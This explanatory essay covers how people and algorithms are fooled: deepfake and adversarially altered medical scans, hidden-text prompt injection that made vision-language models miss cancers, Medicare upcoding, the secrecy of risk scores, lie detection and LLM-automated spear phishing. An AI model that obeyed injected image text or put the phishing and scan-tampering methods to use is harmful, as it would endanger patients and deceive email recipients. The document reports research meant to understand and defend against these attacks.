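According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. A diagnosis of a fake image is accurate if it is the one the image's maker intended.

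In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists on 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fakes from the image models gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The radiologists caught 45% of the fakes and mistook 7.6% of the real images for fakes. They caught 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made from a description and a real, healthy X-ray. Someone who wanted to tamper with a patient's X-ray would probably use the second method.

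These radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, and most of the images were fake. In a hospital, fakes would be rare. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist with the same error rates would reject about 760 of the real ones and would probably still miss the fake. No hospital could work that way, so in practice radiologists have to assume scans are genuine.

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes software that outperformed human experts at detecting fakes in several types of medical image. Its designers trained and tested it on images from twelve generators, so it may do less well if an attacker uses a different one.

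### Changes that fool only the machine

An attacker who needs to fool only software doesn't have to change a scan visibly. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers, modelled on the best published ones, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. They then altered the pixels of each test image very slightly, choosing changes that pushed the classifier toward the wrong answer.

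The method resembles adding many weak good words to an email. Suppose a classifier adds up 15,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.02. Each change moves the score by at most 0.0002, but together they can move it by 3.0, as much as the invented email needed. Neural networks do more than add up weights, but researchers generally think they behave enough like sums for small changes to accumulate.

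| Classifier's accuracy | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Altered images, attacker has the classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered images, attacker has only a similar classifier | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

In the last row, the attacker has only a separately trained classifier of the same design. Most medical classifiers of the time used one of a few well-known designs.

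Finlayson and colleagues judged the changes invisible but did not test whether doctors could see them. A doctor would presumably still recognize an obvious melanoma in an altered image. But in borderline cases, specialists often disagree even about the original image, so a reviewer who disagreed with the software would have no particular reason to suspect tampering.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection when they read images, as they are when they read résumés. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 attempts to get four models from 2024 to overlook confirmed cancer in images from 18 patients. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. In some attempts, they wrote an instruction on the image, in tiny or very faint type, to describe the organ but say it looked healthy.

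| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models were poor at diagnosis even before the attack, given that the researchers had chosen images in which the cancer was easy to see. Asking a second model to check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation did not help. Telling the model to behave ethically helped only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the share of successful attacks from 65% to 28%.

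Some newer models are also vulnerable. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, showed four models 100 clips of surgery and asked, for example, whether there was any bleeding. With misleading text on the screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50% and that of o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 74% to 22%, and its output sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the video. Less conspicuous text, made to look like information from the equipment, usually had a smaller effect. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the results may not apply to later ones.

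Having a doctor examine the image independently is a good safeguard against these two kinds of attack. It gives much less protection against a realistic tumour added to the image, which fools both the doctor and the software. Their agreement then makes the wrong diagnosis look more certain.

### Who could alter a scan

None of these studies reports a real case of someone altering a scan to change a diagnosis. RSNA's release describes fraudulent lawsuits and hacked hospital networks only as risks. An outsider would also have to get access to the scan before the doctor reads it.

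Altering a hospital's scans may be easier than it sounds. In a security test, Mirsky and colleagues secretly connected a small device to the network of a working hospital's CT scanner and used it to intercept and alter scans. The hospital did not encrypt scans on its internal network. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not turn encryption on because "it is not common practice". Security may have improved since 2019, but altering the images now takes less skill. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors can add or remove signs of disease in real scans by following written instructions.

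Some people who might cheat already have access to the medical images. Someone suing over an injury could submit a fake X-ray of a fracture, and patients sometimes bring their hospital a disc of scans from another clinic. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who alters photographs so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery, and an eye doctor who puts a specially designed sticker on the camera lens to make every patient test positive. An insurer could also alter images so that the software rejects operations the insurer doesn't want to pay for.

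Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners add a digital signature to each scan, which would reveal any later change. The standard file format already allowed this in 2019, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it. A signature would not expose the sticker on the lens, because the image would already be altered when the camera signed it.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since radiologists miss so many good forgeries. But there are other reasons to expect few cases. Finlayson and colleagues' scenarios depend on insurers requiring confirmation from software before they pay, which in 2018 was a prediction. Changing the diagnosis codes on the paperwork has also long been an easier way to get more money from a health insurer.

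### How a diagnosis code raises a payment

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, lets its members choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage, instead of traditional coverage. Medicare pays the plan a fixed amount per member. If that amount were the same for everyone, plans would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them, so Medicare pays more for members with costly conditions. This is called risk adjustment. Leaving out some complications, the formula is

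monthly payment = plan's bid × member's risk score

The bid is the plan's estimate of what it costs to cover a person of average health, according to MedPAC (2025), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The risk score, much like a spam score, adds up weights for age, sex and recorded diagnoses. A person of average cost has a score of 1.0.

The weights in this example are invented, but the bid of $1,132 a month is the average for 2026.

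| | Without the extra diagnosis | With the extra diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Narrowed arteries | not recorded | 0.30 |
| **Risk score** | **0.70** | **1.00** |
| **Monthly payment** | **$792** | **$1,132** |

The extra code brings the plan about $4,100 a year, whether or not the plan provides more care. Choosing codes because they raise payment is called upcoding, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest it is arguably already an adversarial attack on a payment algorithm.

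The code may also be true, like a hidden list of real skills in a résumé. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* explains that Medicare calculates the weights from people in traditional coverage, where doctors have less reason to record every condition. Suppose those doctors record narrowed arteries only in serious cases, which cost $4,100 more a year to treat. A plan that screens all its members will also find mild cases, which might cost only $500 more. Medicare then overpays by $3,600 for each mild case, although nobody has lied, because the code no longer indicates the same costs as it did when Medicare set its weight.

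### A price change that did not change the patients

Members with more diagnoses might be sicker. To measure how strongly payment influences the codes, a researcher needs a case in which the payment changed but the patients did not. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a 1988 change in Medicare's payments to hospitals.

Medicare paid hospitals a set price for each type of case. Many types came in pairs, one for patients with complications and one for patients without, and a patient's age could also qualify them for the better-paid type. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, a summary of the study, explains that Medicare dropped the age rule after finding that patients without complications cost about the same whatever their age. When Medicare then recalculated the prices, those for types with complications rose by 11% on average,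 and those for types without fell by 6%.

Recording a complication therefore became more profitable, by amounts that varied between illnesses. Using a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that hospitals moved more patients into the better-paid categories where the price gap had widened most. This earned them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, or gave those patients more or better care.

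A sudden increase in actual complications is unlikely to have followed Medicare's new prices so closely, so the study is strong evidence that payment changes what hospitals record. Some of the extra complications may still have been real ones that hospitals had not previously recorded. The data are also more than 30 years old and concern hospitals, not private plans.

### What the extra codes cost today

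MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (March 2026) estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they had traditional coverage. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding. Most of the rest is because private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

MedPAC projects that risk scores for members of private plans will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut the plans' scores by at least 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high. The cut recovers money but barely weakens the incentive to add codes, since the extra diagnosis in the example would still earn about $3,800 a year. It also penalises plans that add few codes. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight companies had scores more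 than 20% above those in traditional Medicare.

Changing the formula has had a larger effect. Medicare phased in a new version, V28, between 2024 and 2026. It reclassified some of the most commonly recorded diagnoses to make them harder to exploit, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*. MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the difference in scores by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years.

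Insurers and their allies dispute these estimates. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, a group that defends the private plans, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. That analysis puts the difference due to coding at only 1.5% to 2%. If that figure measures the same thing as MedPAC's 10%, the 5.9% cut already takes back more than the extra codes bring in. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argued in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS had rejected an earlier MedPAC estimate by keeping the cut at the legal minimum. This argument is weak, because CMS has never gone above the minimum, whatever the estimates were.

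In June, MedPAC (2026) acknowledged that, after adjusting for demographic differences, it attributes the plans' higher scores to coding rather than worse health. If the plans' members really are sicker, its estimate is too high. The $22 billion also includes true diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded, so it is not an estimate of fraud. The size of the overpayment is therefore uncertain, but even by the insurers' preferred figure, plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for similar people.

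### Mistakes that take years to surface

An email user who finds spam in the inbox can report it at once. If an attacker removes a tumour from a scan, the patient has no reason to question the result until symptoms appear, when the cancer may be harder to treat. An added tumour is likely to be discovered sooner, because a biopsy would find nothing. But the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment thought that a third of the added tumours called for an immediate biopsy or surgery, and surgery is harder to reverse than sending a legitimate email to the spam folder.

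With billing codes, hardly anyone has a reason to complain. Plans use much of the extra money for benefits such as dental care, so their members gain. Taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums cover the cost. MedPAC estimates that the whole $76 billion adds about $175 a year to each person's premium, which nobody could trace to a particular code.

The people who run these systems also react slowly. MedPAC's estimate for 2026 relies on risk scores from 2024, and V28 took three years to phase in. Hospital software can take even longer to change. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most US hospitals were still using a list of diagnosis codes published in 1978, even though its replacement came out in 1990.

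## Keeping the rules secret: welfare fraud and criminal risk scores

Medicare publishes the weights in its payment formula, so a health plan can look up what an extra diagnosis is worth. Agencies that score people for fraud or crime often refuse to publish theirs, because they expect people to exploit the information. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives the example of the US tax authority, which hides both the formula it uses to choose tax returns for audit and each return's score. A Dutch court heard the same argument for secrecy in a case about welfare fraud.

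### What SyRI linked

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system that linked files from different agencies to find people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour rules. The Hague District Court's 2020 judgment on SyRI, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*, lists 17 categories of data the system could use, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, fines, benefits and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that did not qualify.

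Municipalities and other agencies had to apply to the responsible minister for each project, which typically covered one neighbourhood. A separate foundation replaced names and addresses with codes, ran the linked files through a risk model and restored the identities of anyone the model flagged. Government analysts then decided whom to investigate. A report on someone could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell that person.

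Much like a spam filter, the risk model gave points for each risk indicator and flagged cases that reached a preset cut-off. The State told the court that the points depended partly on rarity, with rarer indicators earning more. Few people rent several lock-up garages, one of the State's examples, but this is a sign of fraud only if people who commit fraud do it more often than others. A naive Bayes spam filter makes the same kind of comparison for every word. The State said it had verified its indicators in practice, but gave the court no way to check this.

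### Why the State kept the model secret

The State withheld the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. The few indicators that became public suggest that some people could have done so. One was a bank account that a welfare recipient had reported to the tax authority but not to the social services. Someone who learned of this indicator could report the account to both, which is what the State wants, or hide it from both. An earlier project, from 2005, compared welfare recipients' water consumption with their registered living situation in 65 municipalities. A person who falsely claimed to live in an empty flat could have left a tap running to make it seem occupied.

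People may also adjust their conduct to obey the law. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a law that interferes with private life must be clear enough for people to do so. The court did not decide whether the SyRI law met this requirement, because it found that the law breached the Convention for another reason.

### What the court decided

The court accepted much of the State's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim and that the government should use new technology to link files. It noted that nobody disputed the State's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud.

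However, Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, allows such interference only if it is proportionate, and the court concluded that nobody could verify whether SyRI was. The State described the model as a simple decision tree that did not learn by itself, but the court could not confirm even that. People flagged by the model would have had trouble defending themselves without knowing how it worked. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. No independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used. The court therefore ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

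The court objected to the lack of insight into the model without legal safeguards to make up for it, so a secret model that an independent body inspects might still be lawful. It did not rule on whether secrecy prevents gaming, or that every risk model must be public. It also refused to order the State to disclose the models from two projects, noting that the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure for that.

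SyRI's operation was more secret than a spam filter's. A spammer can send test messages and see which ones get through, but a person whom SyRI flagged might never find out, and so could learn little about the model. The secrecy also prevented people from challenging a wrong report.

### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. One commercial program, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who was driving a car that had been used in a shooting. Loomis denied taking part. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk.

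Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's validity because the company kept its method secret, but he lost. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, subject to certain limits and cautions. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains that the court found no violation of Loomis's rights because the sentencing judge had also relied on other, independent factors. The company defended its secrecy by calling the algorithm a trade secret, an argument about competitors rather than the gaming that the Dutch government feared.

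The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. Its rules are public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the PSA's nine factors and the points for each.

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, only some of which affect the risk scores. The table lists all nine PSA factors, grouping related ones, and the main subjects of the COMPAS questionnaire. The last two columns are judgements about each input, since no study has tested every input.

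| Input | Tool | Could a defendant change it? | Could a defendant misstate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Both | No | Hardly, because official records show it |
| Current charge is for a violent offence | PSA | Not after the offence | No, police and prosecutors choose the charge |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | PSA | Not after the arrest | No, court records show it |
| Past convictions (misdemeanour, felony, violent) | PSA; COMPAS also covers criminal history | Only by avoiding new ones | Only if the records have gaps |
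| Past sentence to jail or prison | PSA | No | Only if the records have gaps |
| Missed court dates (past two years, earlier) | PSA | Yes, by attending future hearings | No, court records show them |
| Work, schooling and housing | COMPAS | Slowly | Yes, unless someone checks |
| Drug use | COMPAS | With difficulty | Yes, unless someone tests for it |
| Crimes and drug use among friends and family | COMPAS | Friends slowly, family no | Yes |
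| Attitudes and feelings | COMPAS | Perhaps | Yes, and nobody can check |

The tool with public rules is therefore harder to game. A defendant who knew the whole PSA formula would still have almost nothing to falsify. The main thing they could do to help their score is attend every hearing, because one missed date in the past two years adds 2 points to a score for missing court that goes up to 7. The court wants defendants to attend, so this would be improvement rather than gaming.

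COMPAS is more exposed to false answers, though perhaps only slightly. Cane writes in *State v. Loomis*, a summary of the case for law students, that COMPAS risk scores rely mostly on static information about the defendant. Hiding the weights does little to prevent lying. Participants in the Kenyan experiment often guessed wrong about a hidden formula, but anyone can guess that admitting to drug use will not lower a risk score.

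### Officials can change the inputs too

A defendant cannot edit a court record, but the people who prepare a score have more opportunity to influence it. An officer who books someone for a violent offence instead of a lesser one changes a PSA factor. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), guidance from the organisation that supports the tool's users, requires staff to score only the nine factors and follow fixed definitions. This limits their discretion over the score, but police officers can still decide which charge to book.

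The best-known evidence of officials manipulating a score comes from welfare, not criminal justice. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover studied a Colombian poverty score that determined who could get benefits. When local officials received the formula, an unusual number of households suddenly began to score just inside the eligibility limit. Camacho and Conover attribute this to corruption. Keeping the formula from the public would not have prevented the manipulation, which depended on officials knowing it.

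### The best case for secrecy

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe four ways to game an algorithm. People can avoid being assessed, change their behaviour, report false information, or flood the system with misleading cases. Secrecy is one countermeasure, along with collecting more data, changing the rule often and relying on features that are hard to change.

In their example of highway policing, drug rings gain more than innocent drivers when a rule becomes known. Guidelines for US officers listed a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener as signs of a drug courier. A drug ring that learns these signs can give its drivers more keys and clean the cars. Innocent drivers have little reason to study the guidelines, since they risk only a short delay.

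Suppose police search 100 drivers who fit the description, and 20 are carrying drugs. If 15 of those 20 work for a ring that learns the rule and makes sure its couriers no longer fit the description, police will search only the other 85 drivers, of whom 5 are carrying drugs. The share of searched drivers who are innocent rises from 80% to 94%, and the couriers who still get caught are the less organised ones.

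Disclosure can also increase fraud even if nobody changes a feature. Suppose a benefits office can investigate 100 of its 10,000 claimants. If nobody knows how it chooses them, each claimant can only assume a 1% chance of being investigated. If the office publishes its rule, 9,900 people can work out that they are safe, provided cheating would not raise their score. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, makes this argument about tax audits. The argument applies better to SyRI than to the PSA, because every defendant the PSA covers is already before a court.

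One alternative to secrecy is to rely on features people cannot easily change, such as postcode, income or occupation, but Bambauer and Zarsky point out that this may shift errors onto people in poor neighbourhoods and low-paid jobs. The PSA has a related drawback, because it uses criminal records that defendants cannot fake, and so even those who have reformed cannot remove old convictions from their scores.

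### The best case for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies overstate the threat of gaming. They use an invented tool for parole decisions to show three places where a score can go wrong. The recorded data may not match the prisoner's real circumstances, those circumstances may not predict rearrest well, and rearrest may be a poor measure of violent crime, which is what the parole board cares about. A prisoner may be able to exploit the first two gaps but not the third, because the agency chooses what to predict. Publishing that choice therefore gives prisoners no way to game the score, but lets everyone debate whether rearrest is a fair substitute for violent crime.

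The same reasoning supports publishing where the data come from and usually which features a tool uses. If an agency still fears gaming, it can keep the weights secret, which makes it hard for people to work out which changes would help them. Not every change is gaming, since a prisoner who finds work or leaves a gang to get parole may really be less likely to reoffend.

More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg argue that even a lie can correct a wrong decision. If the board wants to detain only violent people, a prisoner who is likely to be rearrested only for a minor drug offence can hide an addiction and get the decision the board would want. But a violent prisoner can tell the same lie, and the tool cannot distinguish between the two prisoners.

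Cofone and Strandburg's claim that complicated models are hard to game also needs qualification. Lowd and Meek's spam filters had a huge number of features, and adding a few dozen words still got spam past them. But finding those words took many test messages, and a defendant usually gets one score at a time. Cofone and Strandburg also expect false information to be rare, because most data come from third parties. This is true of the PSA but not of a questionnaire.

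Agencies may have other motives for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg note that a feature that is easy to game is often only loosely connected to what the agency wants to know. Hiding the feature prevents gaming, but it also hides how weak the evidence behind the score is. An agency could instead look for better evidence, which would make the score both more accurate and harder to game.

Whether to keep a rule secret depends on the feature it uses, so neither article settles the dispute. Secrecy helps most when an agency uses a score to choose whom to investigate and cheats can easily remove the signs that raise it, as with some of SyRI's indicators. Publishing a formula based on court records carries little risk. Even when some indicators have to stay hidden, an agency can still tell people which of their data it used and let independent experts test the indicators.

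### How little anyone has measured

There is very little direct evidence that claimants or defendants game scores like these. The Dutch State justified secrecy with a prediction about what citizens could do. Bambauer and Zarsky classify ways of gaming, and Cofone and Strandburg work out when it would be worthwhile, but neither article measures how often it happens. The Colombian case is about officials rather than claimants or defendants. The Kenyan experiment measured the loss caused by disclosure, but only for phone habits that people could change within a week.

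Gaming could be common despite the lack of evidence. A successful lie on a questionnaire looks like an honest answer, and researchers outside an agency cannot see a secret rule, so they cannot study how people react to it. Agencies could find out more by comparing defendants' answers with independent records, or by disclosing a rule in some places first and checking whether its predictions get worse there.

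### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk many systems that help authorities decide on public benefits or assess the risk of reoffending. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

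These terms fit hidden text in an application better than they fit a claimant who keeps savings in cash. The claimant has changed a fact the system measures, and it is unclear whether that counts as exploiting a weakness in it. Article 15 does not require authorities to keep their scoring rules secret. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a points system like the one the Dutch State described might fall outside it.

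The original text applied these duties to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so whether Article 15 binds a provider in December 2026 depends on that amendment.

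## How people are deceived when they decide

If people can manipulate an algorithm's inputs, one remedy is to let a person make the decision, or at least check it. This helps only if the person is harder to fool than the algorithm, or falls for different tricks. Psychologists have tested how well people recognise lies, and security researchers have tested how well people recognise phishing emails, which filters also have to detect.

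### Telling lies from truths

In a typical lie detection experiment, volunteers watch short recordings of strangers and say who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and in most studies half the statements were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment.

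The people judging the statements were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe the speakers, so they recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Their verdicts were very weak evidence, because they also called 39% of the true statements lies. In a naive Bayes filter, the verdict "lie" would have a weight of about 0.2, a tenth of the weight of "refinance" in the invented email.

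People are deceived partly because liars give few visible signs. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no connection with it, yet many people still expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. People judging whether a speaker was lying were right 50.5% of the time with silent video and 54% when they could also hear the speaker. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest person with a lot to lose may look like a liar.

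Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and other professionals were no better than other people at detecting lies when both groups judged the same statements. Talent for it seems to be rare too. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that when Bond and DePaulo looked at individual scores, the best was about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced.

Critics object that many laboratory lies are trivial and the liar has nothing to lose. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies and lies told during criminal interrogations, and that accuracy for high-stakes lies is still within a few points of 50%. The equal mix of lies and truths is also artificial, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines this problem in a reanalysis of the same data. Because people recognise truths more often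 than lies, Bond and DePaulo estimate that accuracy would be about 60% if almost every statement were true and 48% if almost every one were a lie. Even 60% would be a poor result if almost every statement were true, because someone who believed everything would be right almost every time, though they would catch no liars.

A more serious limitation, which Bond and DePaulo acknowledge, is that the judges had to decide on the spot. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. The 54% figure therefore applies much better to an interviewer who relies on impressions than to one who checks references.

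### Phishing written for one person

In generic phishing, attackers send everyone the same message, while in spear phishing they use details about the recipient. Writing a separate email for each person used to take too long for large campaigns, but language models can now write these emails automatically.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 volunteers, recruited mainly through universities. The volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and expected "targeted marketing emails". One group got a generic message. The second got an email in which human experts offered everyone the same research collaboration. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote an individual email. For the fourth, the tool did the same with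 a person's help.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Their program looked up each recipient's email address, turned the first five search results into a profile and wrote an email based on it. The table shows what share of recipients clicked on the link.

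| Email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Czybik and colleagues, about 7,700 people |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by a language model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by a language model with human help | 56% | not tested |

In both experiments, personalised emails did much better than generic ones. Their results differ on whether language models write them as well as people do. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own computers. The human writers also had different tasks, since Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for about 25 people and Czybik and colleagues wrote each one for a single recipient. With groups of about 25, Heiding and colleagues' experiment was also too small to detect a moderate difference between the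 experts and the model.

An attacker might prefer the language model even if its emails are less convincing. Czybik and colleagues estimate that personalisation costs about $0.03 per email. At a click rate of 10%, that comes to about $0.30 per click. A human writer with a click rate of 24.2% would have to produce each email for about $0.07 to match that cost.

Clicking on a link is only the first step in most attacks, and neither click rate measures how many people would have typed in a password. But other evidence suggests that people find these emails convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated how suspicious various emails seemed. On average, those who saw real spear-phishing emails rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones, while those who saw emails that a language model had based on social media posts rated them 0.36 points less suspicious.

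### People and classifiers with the same emails

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) gave the same 146 emails to 30 people and six classifiers. ChatGPT had drafted the emails for an invented energy company, mostly in pairs, such as a phishing email about a payroll change and its harmless counterpart. The participants first read nine tips on recognising phishing and took a short quiz.

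| | People | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All emails judged correctly | 82.1% | 96.5% |
| Phishing caught | 74.7% | 95.7% |
| Legitimate emails flagged | 11.2% | about 3% |

People were much better at recognising phishing than at recognising lies. Their verdict of "phishing" would have a weight of about 1.9 in a naive Bayes filter, nearly ten times that of the verdict "lie". They also had some sense of when they might be wrong, as their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 70 when they were wrong.

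The comparison favoured the classifiers because in each test they had learned from about 130 labelled emails of the same kind, which the participants had not seen. Even so, three of the six classifiers did worse than the people. The emails were also not written to beat any particular classifier, so the 96.5% is like a spam filter's accuracy before senders react to it.

People relied partly on warning signs, such as links, urgent language and senders from outside the company. The more of these signs an email had, the more often they flagged it as phishing, even if it was legitimate. A phisher can therefore make an email more likely to get past people, as with a filter, by leaving out the features that count against it.

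Large language models can also detect phishing emails well, but their results need the same care. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). With so few, a model that flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

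*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models reached 95% accuracy, but that attacks using rewritten emails, prompt injection or a switch of language succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla.

### What training changes

Many organisations send employees fake phishing emails and give a lesson to those who click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and the usual annual security course in a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months and concluded that both kinds of training had limited value.

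Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that training reduced successful phishing by just 1.7%. SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that click rates did not improve over time and that 56% of employees clicked at least once. The subject of the email made a far bigger difference. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Choosing a better subject can therefore help a phisher much more than training staff helps an employer.

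Employees can still protect one another by reporting suspicious emails. In a simulated campaign sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). If the first reports arrive early enough, the security team can remove the email from other inboxes before most people open it.

### A program that learns to steer people

A phisher who sends out different emails and keeps the ones that work is testing people much as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer tested a filter. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the process for simple choices. Their method has three steps:

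1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what has happened so far.
2. Train a second program, the adversary, against this model of human behaviour. The adversary controls what the model sees or earns, and scores points when the model does what the adversary wants.
3. Let the adversary interact with new people. In two of the three tasks, the model follows each person's choices so that the adversary can adapt to them.

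Training the adversary took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with volunteers, so it trained against a model of human behaviour instead. A spammer can use a private copy of a filter in much the same way.

In one task, participants chose between a left and a right square 100 times. Some choices earned a smiley face and one cent. The adversary's goal was to make people choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it controlled when they were assigned. The researchers trained the model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

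The adversary managed this mainly by hiding rewards. It gave people some early rewards for choosing the target, and assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when they were unlikely to choose it. For example, someone who tried the other square and won nothing would often go back to the target in the next round, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in that round. The participants drew a reasonable conclusion from the rewards the adversary let them see.

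Another task tested attention. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up 10%. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each participant was doing. People made 11.7 mistakes on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. With the random order, people were more likely to press the bar by mistake late in the task, and the adversary put more of the rare shapes there.

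The last task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary set the repayment. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible paid back generous shares at first to win trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. Another adversary, trained to make both players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can also steer people toward a fair result.

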